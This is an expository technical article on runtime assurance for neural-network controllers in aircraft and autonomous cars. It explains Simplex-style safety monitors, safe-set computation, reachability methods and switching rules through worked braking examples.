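# Runtime assurance for learned controllers: safety monitors and fallback control in aircraft and self-driving vehicles

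## The architecture and the problem it answers

Runtime assurance is a way to keep a machine safe when its controller has not been fully verified. Engineers pair that controller, now often a neural network, with a simpler safety layer. The safety layer monitors the machine and overrides the controller when the machine is about to enter a state from which no command could keep it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, lists uses in road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms.

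### The one-in-a-billion requirement

The pattern addresses a problem of evidence that is most severe in aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for airliners, defines a failure as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as a probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ or less per flight hour, or about one in a billion. No single failure may be catastrophic. The FAA treats the number as a guideline, and meeting it provides some of the evidence for approval but not necessarily enough.

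Testing cannot supply that evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about $10^{10}$ hours between failures, so a tester with one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see it fail once. Testing ten copies at once shortens the wait to about 114,000 years, and testing ten thousand shortens it to 114. Even then, one failure is very weak statistical evidence. Finding and fixing bugs along the way does not make testing feasible either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the bug records of six real programs and estimated that exposing the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

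The same arithmetic applies to conventional flight software, and its developers rely instead on written requirements, reviews, and tests that they can trace to particular lines of code. A large neural network has no lines of code that a reviewer could match to a requirement.

The remaining option is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the controller meets a specification. Researchers have done this for some neural controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the complexity of these systems often rules out a rigorous guarantee. That is still largely the case for the largest models, for which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports two severe difficulties. Proofs are hard to scale to models of this size, and they require a precise statement of what to prove, which is hard to write because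 people state safety requirements in terms of objects and distances while the network processes pixels.

### One control cycle

In control theory, the state of a machine is the set of numbers that describe its condition at one moment. For a car approaching a stopped obstacle, its speed and its distance from the obstacle are enough. A command is an instruction to the machine's actuators, such as an acceleration or a steering angle. A controller is a rule that turns states into commands, many times a second.

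The high-performance primary controller is in charge by default but is not trusted for safety. The other parts are trusted. A safety monitor decides whether the primary controller may stay in charge, a switch carries out the decision, and a fallback controller takes over when the primary controller is switched out. Hobbs and colleagues describe the trusted parts as a single function that takes the current state $x$ and the primary controller's desired command $u_{\text{des}}$, and returns the command the machine receives, $u_{\text{act}}$. The function aims to keep the system safe and, subject to that, to keep $u_{\text{act}}$ as close as possible to $u_{\text{des}}$.

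Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 50 m away and can brake at 6 m/s². Its primary controller is a neural network that can command up to 2 m/s² of acceleration, and the control cycle repeats every tenth of a second. One cycle goes as follows.

1. The network reads the sensors and proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s².
2. The monitor works out where that command would lead. After a tenth of a second the car would be 48.0 m from the obstacle and moving at 20.2 m/s. Stopping from a speed $v$ with braking $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/2b$, here 34.0 m.
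3. Since 34.0 m is less than 48.0 m, the car could still stop afterwards, and the switch passes the network's command to the engine.

Now put the same car, at the same speed, 35 m from the obstacle. The same command would leave it 33.0 m away and needing 34.0 m to stop. The monitor refuses, the switch hands control to the fallback, and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². The car stops after 33.3 m, with 1.7 m to spare. (The example ignores the time that real brakes take to respond.)

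At 35 m the car was not yet in danger, but the monitor intervened because of where the command would have taken it. The monitor did not evaluate whether accelerating was sensible driving. It needed only a model of how the car moves and a reliable fallback.

Switching completely between two controllers in this way is called the Simplex architecture. A safety filter instead changes the network's command only as much as safety requires. At 35 m, the fallback braked at the full 6 m/s², while a safety filter would have braked at about 1 m/s² for that cycle, the least that still left the car room to stop.

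The names of the parts vary. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues) calls them an advanced controller, a decision module and a baseline controller. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues), which describes an industry standard for the pattern, calls the primary controller a complex function and the fallback a recovery function. It adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the trusted parts use it.

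### Simplex and the spread of the idea

The Simplex architecture began as a way to introduce new control software into a running system while keeping the old controller available in case the new one malfunctioned. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described this use in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process.

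Lui Sha, one of the four authors, turned this into a general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo's lecture slides on the article, which share its title, list neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that Sha allows on the high-performance side, so the principle covered learned controllers from early on. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha, described the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

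Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the principle with a sorting program. A programmer has a slow sorting routine that she has proved correct and a fast one that she has not. She lets the fast routine rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast routine overruns its time limit, the slow routine sorts the list. The output is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast routine, and is usually produced quickly.

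A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell, when it is issued, whether it is correct. Sha's solution was to check only whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would produce. The system rejects any command that might lead outside this set of recoverable states and accepts the rest, even though they may not be correct.

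Sha's main practical example was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. According to Sha, when the normal controller is flying the 777, the aircraft should stay within the envelope in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. He states this as a design principle and does not describe the switching logic, so the example is better evidence that aircraft makers accept pairing a complex controller with a proven one than that they use every part of Simplex. The 777's normal controller is also conventional software, not a learned controller.

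The term runtime assurance came from aerospace. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, an Air Force study by Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013), helped to spread it. The study credits the original concept to Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, around 2002, and notes its similarity to Simplex. It describes runtime assurance as essentially a fallback mechanism that must reliably detect potential problems and invoke a recovery that keeps the system safe, perhaps with reduced performance. Also in 2013, the Air Force Research Laboratory began a project with Barron Associates to build a framework for untrusted flight software, according to Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*.

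### Redundancy and alarms

Runtime assurance differs from plain redundancy, which aircraft already have in their spare computers. Redundancy protects well against hardware failures, because separate boxes with separate power supplies seldom fail together. It does much less against design errors. Three copies of one neural network give the same wrong answer to the same input, so a vote among them can't correct it.

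The obvious improvement is to have separate teams write separate versions. Butler and Finelli considered a system that runs three versions once a second and follows the majority, where each version fails once in a million executions. They calculated that if the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in a single hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. The best-known test of the independence assumption, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Coincident errors were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

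Sha also objected to the cost of developing several versions. In his model, as Foo summarises it, a program's reliability rises with the effort spent on it and falls with its complexity, and all the versions must share a fixed budget. With one unit of complexity and ten of effort, the formula gives a single program a reliability of 0.90. Three programs with a third of the effort each, combined by majority vote, reach only 0.83, even assuming that they fail independently. On this view, the priority is a simple, reliable core, and diversity for its own sake may reduce reliability.

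The fallback in runtime assurance is therefore not a copy of the primary controller and has no vote. It does less, and this simplicity makes it possible to verify. But the same calculation of how much testing is needed applies to the safety layer. Hook and colleagues require the monitor, the switch and the recovery system to meet the highest level of rigour that the whole system needs. The architecture keeps this requirement but moves it to a part of the system small enough to meet it.

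Hobbs and colleagues consider the power to alter an unsafe command the critical feature of runtime assurance, which distinguishes it from a monitor that only raises an alarm. An alarm works only if someone is awake, attentive and quick enough to respond, which is why the automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters flies the recovery itself.

### What the separation promises

The main attraction of the design is that a sound safety layer keeps the machine safe whatever command the primary controller proposes. Developers could therefore retrain or replace a learned controller without invalidating the safety argument. Hobbs and colleagues claim that engineers need not repeat the verification when the primary controller changes, and that verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled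 Systems* (2020) applies the claim to learned components, which may still behave unexpectedly as long as this doesn't affect safety.

This claim is only about safety. A badly retrained network might accelerate at every obstacle and have the fallback stop the car each time, which would be safe but useless. Hobbs and colleagues do not mean runtime assurance to replace all confidence in the primary controller, and Hook and colleagues think the case for approval is stronger with some evidence that the controller works under stated conditions. Such evidence seems to matter because real safety layers can fail, and a network that seldom needs the fallback relies on them less often.

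The promise depends on the answers to five questions.

- Is the safe set correct? This is the set of states from which the machine can keep to the safety rules at all later times. On a wet road that halves the car's braking to 3 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 66.7 m, yet a monitor built for 6 m/s² would let the network go on accelerating until the gap was about 36 m. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, point out that a physical failure can change a machine's behaviour so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.
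- Does the switch happen in time? At 20 m/s a delay of a tenth of a second costs 2 m, and the car in the example had 1.7 m to spare.
- Does the fallback work from wherever it takes over? Mehmood and colleagues call a provably safe fallback difficult to create for many systems. Nagarajan and colleagues want a suitable monitor and a suitable recovery for every condition in which the primary controller may operate, and would forbid operation wherever either is missing.
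- Does the monitor know the true state? Its arithmetic is worthless if the obstacle is 35 m away and the sensors report an empty road.
- Is there any path around the monitor? A fault in the network's software must not corrupt the trusted parts, hold up their computing time or reach the brakes by another route. Sha and his collaborators proposed putting the simple controller on a programmable chip of its own, where operating-system faults could not touch it.

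## Which states are safe

A car two metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s has not yet broken a rule against collisions, but it needs 33.3 m to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever its controller commands. A monitor therefore has to test whether the car is still in the safe set. If it tested only for collisions, it would leave the network in charge until the impact.

### From rules to safe sets

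Engineers usually write a safety rule as a function $\varphi$ of the state that must not fall below zero. For the car, $\varphi$ is simply the distance $d$ to the obstacle. For two aircraft in formation, in an example from Hobbs and colleagues, it is the distance between them minus 30 m. The constraint set contains the states that break no rule at this moment:

$$C = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every rule } i\}.$$

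A safe set $S$ is a part of the constraint set that the machine, once inside, never leaves. Control theorists call this property forward invariance:

$$S \subseteq C, \qquad x(t_0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge t_0.$$

Forward invariance belongs to the machine and its controller together. The same car has a larger safe set with a fallback that brakes hard than with one that brakes gently. The upper limit is the viability kernel, the largest safe set that any controller could achieve within the limits of the actuators $U$:

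$$K = \{x_0 \in C : \text{some } u(\cdot) \text{ in } U \text{ keeps } x(t) \in C \text{ for all } t \ge t_0\}.$$

### The stopping distance as a boundary

For the car these sets take a few lines of algebra. Its state is the distance $d$ and the speed $v$. If it brakes at 6 m/s² from $(d_0, v_0)$, then after $t$ seconds

$$v(t) = v_0 - 6t, \qquad d(t) = d_0 - v_0 t + 3t^2.$$

It stops after $v_0/6$ seconds, at a distance $d_0 - v_0^2/12$ from the obstacle. That is at least zero exactly when

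$$d_0 \ge \frac{v_0^2}{2 \times 6} = \frac{v_0^2}{12},$$

which is the stopping-distance test that the monitor applied in the example control cycle. Because no command slows the car faster than full braking, no controller could rescue it from a shorter distance, and this safe set is also the viability kernel. The required distance grows with the square of the speed, from 8.3 m at 10 m/s to 75 m at 30 m/s. The plane of distances and speeds therefore has three regions.

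| Region | Condition | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $d \ge v^2/12$ | 33.3 m or more |
| Doomed: no collision yet, but one is unavoidable | $0 \le d < v^2/12$ | from 0 to 33.3 m |
| Crashed | $d < 0$ | past the obstacle's edge |

Write $h = d - v^2/12$ for the margin. Under an acceleration $u$ it changes at the rate $-v - uv/6$. At the boundary, where $h = 0$, full braking makes this rate zero, and the car follows the boundary down to a standstill. Braking at 5 m/s² makes the rate $-v/6$, and the car slips into the doomed region. Nagumo's theorem generalises the test. Under some smoothness conditions, the set where $h \ge 0$ is forward invariant if and only if $h$ is not decreasing at any point of the boundary. An engineer can therefore confirm a proposed safe set by examining its edge alone. (Some safety filters use a related condition to correct commands.)

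If the fallback braked at only 3 m/s², its safe set would begin twice as far from the obstacle. A car travelling at 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle could still stop with full braking, but the monitor would have to treat it as unsafe because the fallback would not brake that hard. Such a set is correct but conservative, so the safety layer takes control earlier than it has to.

### Computing the region beforehand

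The car's safe set is explicit, meaning that a known function marks its boundary:

$$S = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

The monitor only has to evaluate $h$ in each control cycle. Finding $h$ is harder, and for most machines no one can do it by hand.

One method is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls whenever the fallback controller is active. If the quantity starts below some level, it stays below it, so the region below that level is a safe set if every state in it obeys the rules. Hobbs and colleagues work through a mass on a damped spring whose position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$ must both stay between −1 and 1. The function $L = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2$ falls at the rate $0.2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$, so the ellipse $L \le 1$ is a safe set. It covers about 69% of the permitted square and leaves out some safe states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent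 Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, attribute much of this loss to shape, because regions of this kind are symmetric and convex and the true region may be neither. A single function for all operating conditions must also suit the worst of them.

A barrier certificate asks for less. It does not have to fall everywhere, only to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones. In the simplest form of the definition that Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use, it is a function $B$ with three levels $\gamma \le \delta < \eta$ such that

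- $B(x) \le \gamma$ in every starting state,
- $B(x) \ge \eta$ in every unsafe state, and
- if $B(x) \le \delta$ now, then $B \le \delta$ at the next step, whatever disturbance occurs.

The machine starts below $\delta$ and can never cross it, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the boundary of the viability kernel itself. It assigns each state a value, the smallest margin that the best possible control would leave over the next $T$ seconds:

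$$V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{0 \le t \le T} \varphi(x(t)), \qquad S = \{x : V(x) > 0\}.$$

Over a long enough horizon, the car's value is $d - v^2/12$. At 20 m/s, that is 1.7 m when the obstacle is 35 m away and −3.3 m when it is 30 m away. The method can account for disturbances by computing the value under the worst-case disturbance. It also supplies a fallback controller, which issues the command that raises the value most.

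The horizon $T$ has to be at least as long as the recovery. A car braking fully from 20 m/s covers 17 m in the first second. With $T = 1$, every state at that speed with the obstacle more than 17 m away would count as safe. At 20 m, however, the crash is already unavoidable, but it would happen after the forecast ends.

Classical solvers compute $V$ at every point of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used 81 points per variable for a two-aircraft chase with three state variables, about 530,000 points in total. The same resolution would take about 280 billion points for six variables and $6 \times 10^{24}$ for the thirteen that describe a quadrotor drone. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) puts the practical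 limit at five or six variables.

### Simulating the fallback from the present state

The monitor does not need a map of all the safe states, since it only has to judge the one that the machine is about to enter. It can simulate what would happen if the fallback took over there. This is the implicit representation. Let $x_b(t)$ be the state after $t$ seconds of fallback control starting from $x$. Then

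$$S = \{x : x_b(t) \in C \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \text{ and } x_b(T) \in S_b\}.$$

Here $S_b$ is the backup set, a small set of states known to be safe indefinitely. Without it, the simulation would have to run forever, because a recovery that stays safe for ten seconds could still fail later.

Designers usually choose a backup set using what they know about the vehicle. For a car or an aircraft that can hover, the natural choice is to stay still in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so it circles in clear air instead. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a spacecraft near a target, which must not touch the target or run out of fuel. Some closed paths around the target need no thrust, and those that stay far enough away form a backup set.

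Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s, 35 m from the obstacle. After one second of the simulated fallback, it is 18 m away and moving at 14 m/s. After two seconds it is 7 m away at 8 m/s, and after three it is 2 m away at 2 m/s. It then stops short of the obstacle, inside the backup set, so the state passes. If the car starts 30 m away at the same speed, the simulated car reaches the obstacle after 2.3 seconds, still moving at 6.3 m/s, so the state fails.

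This check can miss a collision because a computer evaluates the simulated path only at separate moments. With a step of one second at 20 m/s, the simulated car moves 20 m between evaluations and could pass right through another vehicle. Smaller steps help, as does a safety margin large enough to cover the distance travelled between steps. The check is also fragile when the backup set has no width, as is true of many. The car, for example, is in its backup set only at a speed of exactly zero, so the slightest push takes it out. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend showing that some controller brings the machine back to the set, or finding a larger safe region around it.

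### What each representation costs

An explicit region is computed during design, so the check on board takes very little computation. As the number of state variables grows, though, the region becomes impossible to compute or too cautious. An implicit check needs one simulated recovery per cycle, which is usually feasible even for a complicated machine. It is also easier to adapt. When the road turns wet, the monitor can change the braking deceleration in its simulation from 6 to 3 m/s², while a precomputed region that did not allow for wet roads would have to be recomputed.

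The implicit check can fail because its forecast is wrong. If the brakes deliver 5.4 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, the simulation approves the state at 35 m, but the real car hits the obstacle at 4.7 m/s. An explicit region built on the same wrong figure would fail in the same way, but a simulation accumulates further error the longer the recovery takes. Given bounds on the error, the monitor could compute and check every path the machine might take. Jäger and colleagues describe why this is hard to do on board. At every step, the computer must enclose a curved set of possible states in a simpler shape, which adds states the machine can't reach. These extra states accumulate, and the calculation may not finish within the control cycle.

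In practice, engineers combine the two representations. A larger precomputed backup set shortens the recovery that the monitor has to simulate. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) compute a coarse, cautious safe set offline, then use local checks during flight to restore safe states that it wrongly excludes. This raised success rates in simulated drone racing. Jäger and colleagues do nearly all the computation at design time, producing regions for separate ranges of operating conditions, and the robot assembles the relevant ones as it drives. On a wheeled robot following a path, with two state variables (sideways offset and heading error), the decision took 0.028 ms on average and at most 4.13 ms, which is less than a tenth of the control period.

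### Learned safe sets

The main recent attempt to avoid using a grid replaces it with a neural network. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network to approximate $V$ by penalising it wherever its output violates the equation that the true value satisfies. The safety layer then contains a neural network that must itself be verified. This is easier than verifying the learned controller, because the network is small (typically three layers of 512 neurons) and the equation precisely defines the correct output.

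Low training error has not been enough to ensure that a learned safe set is correct. Feng and colleagues found that DeepReach alone could converge to physically meaningless values even for a drone moving only up and down. They added simulated trajectories as training examples and then tested the learned sets by sampling. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, the sets that passed covered 94% of the sampled state space, compared with 71% for DeepReach alone. Coverage was 76% compared with zero for a small race car with 7 variables, and 97% compared with 38% for an abstract benchmark with 40. The horizon was one second in all three cases.

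The guarantee behind those figures is statistical. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw $N$ random states from the learned safe set, simulate the learned fallback from each and count the $k$ runs that fail. If

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta,$$

then at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the set is unsafe, with confidence $1-\beta$. Feng and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to one in a thousand and $\beta$ to $10^{-16}$, which takes about 37,000 simulated runs without a failure. Tolerating a few failures can enlarge the set a great deal. In a problem with three vehicles and nine variables, Lin and Bansal raised the assured share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81 by lowering the safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%.

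The 99.9% figure is a share of states drawn at random. A vehicle does not visit states at random, so the figure is not the chance of a safe trip. If a learned controller keeps pushing the vehicle towards the limit, the vehicle will spend its time near the boundary, where the errors are likely to be concentrated.

In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared their method with the older one by Feng and colleagues on the 40-variable benchmark, which has a reference solution. The older method was clearly better by volume, since 0.25% of the states it classified as safe went on to fail, compared with 3.04% for the new method. But Lee and colleagues also inspected 100 two-dimensional slices. The older method drew a boundary with the wrong number of separate curves on 72 of them, compared with 27 for the new method, and drew no boundary at all on 9. These slices fill so little of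 the 40-dimensional space that errors on them barely affect the volume score.

Givens and colleagues changed the training so that the network errs on the side of caution. In a six-variable version of the aircraft chase, their network classified 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach. They then used the network as a safety layer in runs that started from states the exact solution confirmed as safe. Against a pursuer trained to cause collisions, the aircraft still collided in 7.8% of runs, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach and 16% with no safety layer. In the three-variable version, the rate was 0.4%. Near-perfect classification therefore did not ensure safety, probably because the fallback control, taken from the same network, was not good enough to keep the aircraft in safe states. They proved that the exact solution that training aims at never underestimates the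 unsafe region. For the trained network, they offer a bound, based on sampling, that holds for 99% of points.

Hardware tests offer some evidence, but not proof, that neural Hamilton-Jacobi methods can keep vehicles safe. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for states that the network misjudges, train it on them, and report no violations in real autonomous racing. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a safety filter that takes more than 16,000 sensor inputs and avoided collisions on a physical model car.

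Proofs about trained networks exist, mostly for small systems. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a solver that either finds a point where the network's error exceeds a limit or proves that there is none. If it finds one, they retrain the network around that point and run the solver again. When the proof succeeds, it gives a bound $\epsilon$ on the error in $V$ throughout the region examined, so any state there whose learned value exceeds $\epsilon$ is guaranteed to be safe if the model of the machine is right. Their example has two state variables, position and velocity, like the car. Yang (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, obtained verified networks for nine standard control tasks.

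Alavi and colleagues produced formally valid barrier certificates for much larger systems, including a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Their method requires the system to be monotone, meaning that raising one variable never lowers any variable at the next step. It also requires any state higher than an unsafe one to be unsafe. Under those conditions, a finite number of checks at the corners of boxes can verify the certificate for every state inside them. The car approaching an obstacle head-on meets both conditions, because being further along the road or moving faster never makes it safer. A car that can steer round the obstacle does not fit as directly, since moving further to the left may avoid a collision.

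## When to take control away and when to give it back

Even with a correct safe set, a monitor needs a rule for choosing which controller's command reaches the machine in each control cycle. It also needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller once the danger has passed.

### Looking one step ahead

Hobbs and colleagues describe two algorithms for taking control away, one for each way of representing the safe set. Both check the state the machine would reach by the next cycle if the monitor passed the primary controller's command.

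The region-based algorithm uses an explicit safe set $S$ that engineers computed during design.

1. Read the current state $x$ and the primary controller's command $u_{\text{des}}$.
2. Predict the next state $x' = F(x, u_{\text{des}})$, where $F$ is a model of how the machine moves in one control period.
3. If $x'$ is in $S$, pass $u_{\text{des}}$ to the machine. If not, send the fallback's command $u_b(x)$ instead.

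The simulation-based algorithm works without a map of $S$. It starts with the same two steps and then continues as follows.

3. Simulate $N$ further steps from $x'$ with the fallback in control.
4. If all the simulated states obey the safety rules and the last one is in the backup set, pass $u_{\text{des}}$. If not, send the fallback's command.

Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, write both as a single rule, which they released as open-source software:

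$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in S \\ u_b(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The car in the running example used the region-based version, which at 20 m/s accepts the command to accelerate if the gap is at least 36.0 m.

The 2022 text of the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues contains an error that would affect a switch built from it. Before the algorithms, the tutorial introduces a simpler rule that uses only the current safety margin $h(x)$. Equation 22 engages the fallback whenever a condition holds, and equation 23 gives that condition as $h(x) \ge \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive buffer. This puts the fallback in control when the machine is far from danger and the primary controller in control when it is close to danger. The inequality should be $h(x) \le \varepsilon$, as the tutorial's explanation of the example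 requires. Equation 24, the simulation-based counterpart, has the same error. The two algorithms are correct as printed.

### Why one step is enough

The monitor needs to look only a tenth of a second ahead because it checks that the fallback could still recover at the end of that time. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves this by induction over the control cycles.

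Suppose the machine is in $S$. If the monitor accepts the command, the next state is in $S$ because the monitor has just checked that it is. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback acts, and the next state is in $S$ because the fallback never takes the machine out of $S$. The same reasoning applies in every later cycle, so a machine that starts in $S$ stays there, and no state in $S$ breaks a rule. The proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands, so it holds however bad the network is.

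The simulation-based version requires a proof that the fallback keeps the machine in the set of states that pass the test. If the fallback reaches the backup set from some state in $N$ steps, then after one real step under the fallback, the machine is $N-1$ steps away. It stays in the backup set for the remaining step because the fallback never leaves that set, so the new state also passes.

The argument uses several assumptions.

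- The machine starts in $S$. If someone switches the system on when the car is doing 20 m/s with 30 m to go, the proof does not apply.
- The fallback keeps the machine in $S$ using only commands that the actuators can deliver.
- The monitor knows the current state, and its model predicts the next one correctly.
- The chosen command takes effect at once and lasts until the next check.
- The monitor finishes its check within the control period.
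- Nothing goes wrong between checks.

In many designs, the monitor instead simulates the primary controller and switches to the fallback only if the simulated path breaks a rule within some horizon. Miller and colleagues show with a three-state machine that this is unsafe. The fallback can keep the machine in the first state, but the primary controller moves it to the second. The second state breaks no rule, though from there both controllers lead to the third, which does. A monitor that simulates only one step approves the first move, after which the fallback can no longer prevent the violation. A longer horizon does not solve the problem in general, because the path to the unsafe state can always be longer still.

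The same happens with the car. At 20 m/s, the monitor with a two-second horizon would intervene 44 m from the obstacle, which is early enough. At 30 m/s, it would intervene at 64 m, which is too late because the car needs 75 m to stop.

Requiring that recovery be possible can rule out safe behavior, as Miller and colleagues show by changing one transition. The primary controller now returns the machine from the second state to the first, but the fallback would still take it from the second state to the unsafe one. The primary controller could run safely forever, but the monitor never lets it act. A car whose network is about to swerve round an obstacle is in a similar position if its fallback can only brake. To permit the swerve, the monitor would have to rely on the network to complete it, which the architecture is designed to avoid.

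### Allowing for delay

Real brakes take time to respond. Suppose they need 0.2 s, and that in the worst case the car keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² until they act. If the car only just passes one check, the next comes 0.1 s later, so the car may accelerate for 0.3 s before it starts to slow down.

1. Its speed rises to $20 + 2 \times 0.3 = 20.6$ m/s.
2. Meanwhile it covers $20 \times 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.3^2 = 6.09$ m.
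3. Braking from 20.6 m/s at 6 m/s² takes $20.6^2/12 = 35.36$ m.
4. The total is 41.45 m.

The delays raise the threshold from 33.3 m to 41.5 m. The car covers 6.1 m of the extra 8.1 m before the brakes act, and needs the other 2.0 m because it is going faster by then.

A monitor that allowed for the check period but not the brakes' delay would accept the network's command at 36.1 m. It would reject the next one, at 34.1 m, but by the time the brakes acted, the car would be 30.0 m from the obstacle and moving at 20.6 m/s. The car would hit the obstacle at 8 m/s even though the monitor had followed its rule. For the safety proof to hold, the monitor must include in the state any commands sent to the brakes but not yet carried out, and check the state the car will be in when braking begins.

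Design changes can recover some of the distance. Cutting the throttle as soon as the monitor rejects a command, so that the car coasts until the brakes act, lowers the threshold to 40.1 m. Checking every 0.05 s instead of 0.1 s lowers it by almost the same amount.

The simpler rule uses a fixed buffer $\varepsilon$, but the extra distance grows with speed. By the same calculation, it is 4.1 m at 10 m/s, 8.1 m at 20 m/s and 12.1 m at 30 m/s. A buffer large enough for the motorway would make the monitor intervene too early in town, whereas a prediction from the current speed adjusts to both.

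### Checking every state that uncertainty allows

So far we have assumed that the monitor has exact values for the car's speed, distance and braking. Suppose instead that the distance may be wrong by 1 m and the speed by 0.5 m/s, and that the brakes deliver anything from 5.4 to 6 m/s². In the worst case, the car is closer and faster than measured and brakes at only 5.4 m/s². With the same delays, it then needs 48.5 m.

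An engineer can see which combination is worst for a car on a straight road, but an aircraft that turns and climbs in wind may have no single worst case to test. A reach-tube monitor therefore predicts sets of states. It starts with all the states that the measurements allow, then computes a set containing every state the machine could be in after one step, after two, and so on. This sequence of sets is the reach tube. The monitor accepts a command only if every state in the fallback's tube obeys the rules and the last set lies entirely within the backup set. As Hobbs and colleagues note, it must also be impossible for any permitted disturbance to push the machine out of the backup set. The induction then works for sets as it did for single states, provided the true state was in the first set and the disturbances stay within the assumed limits.

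The monitor has to compute the tube of future states for the recovery maneuver. Miller and colleagues tested a monitor that computed an outer bound on the primary controller's future states but in most scenarios compared it only with the unsafe region. In simulations of vehicles following a leader, they commonly found cases in which this monitor allowed a safety violation, as did one that needed less computation because it ran only a sample of simulations. Bounding the uncertainty did not prevent violations when the monitor switched too late for the fallback to recover.

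The main obstacle to using reach tubes on board is computing time. Simple enclosing shapes such as boxes are quick to compute but fit curved sets loosely, so Jäger and colleagues use Taylor models. A Taylor model describes each set with a polynomial, which can follow the set's curves, and adds an interval that bounds the remaining error. A higher-order polynomial is more accurate but takes longer to compute.

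Engineers therefore usually compute tight tubes in advance. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to verify one fallback controller for their wheeled robot, whose control period is 0.05 s. That calculation covered the whole state space and all the path curvatures. A monitor that computed a single tube while running would have much less to do, but it would have to finish within every control period.

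Monitors commonly handle a fixed time budget in two ways. A monitor can first run a quick test against a precomputed region and compute a tube only if that test fails. It can also store the last recovery it verified and execute it if a new calculation runs out of time, which even allows the fallback to be unverified. In either case, the monitor must reject a command if its check doesn't finish in time. The proof requires a completed check only for accepted commands, so a slow calculation reduces performance but not safety, as long as the fallback's command is available without that calculation.

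### Giving control back

An unlatched design returns control to the learned controller as soon as the switching condition ends. The algorithms above are unlatched because they make a new decision in every cycle. A latched design keeps the fallback active until a separate release condition is met, so the switch has to store which controller is active. Hobbs and colleagues list several release conditions, such as following the recovery for a fixed time, reaching a particular configuration, or waiting for a human to assess the problem.

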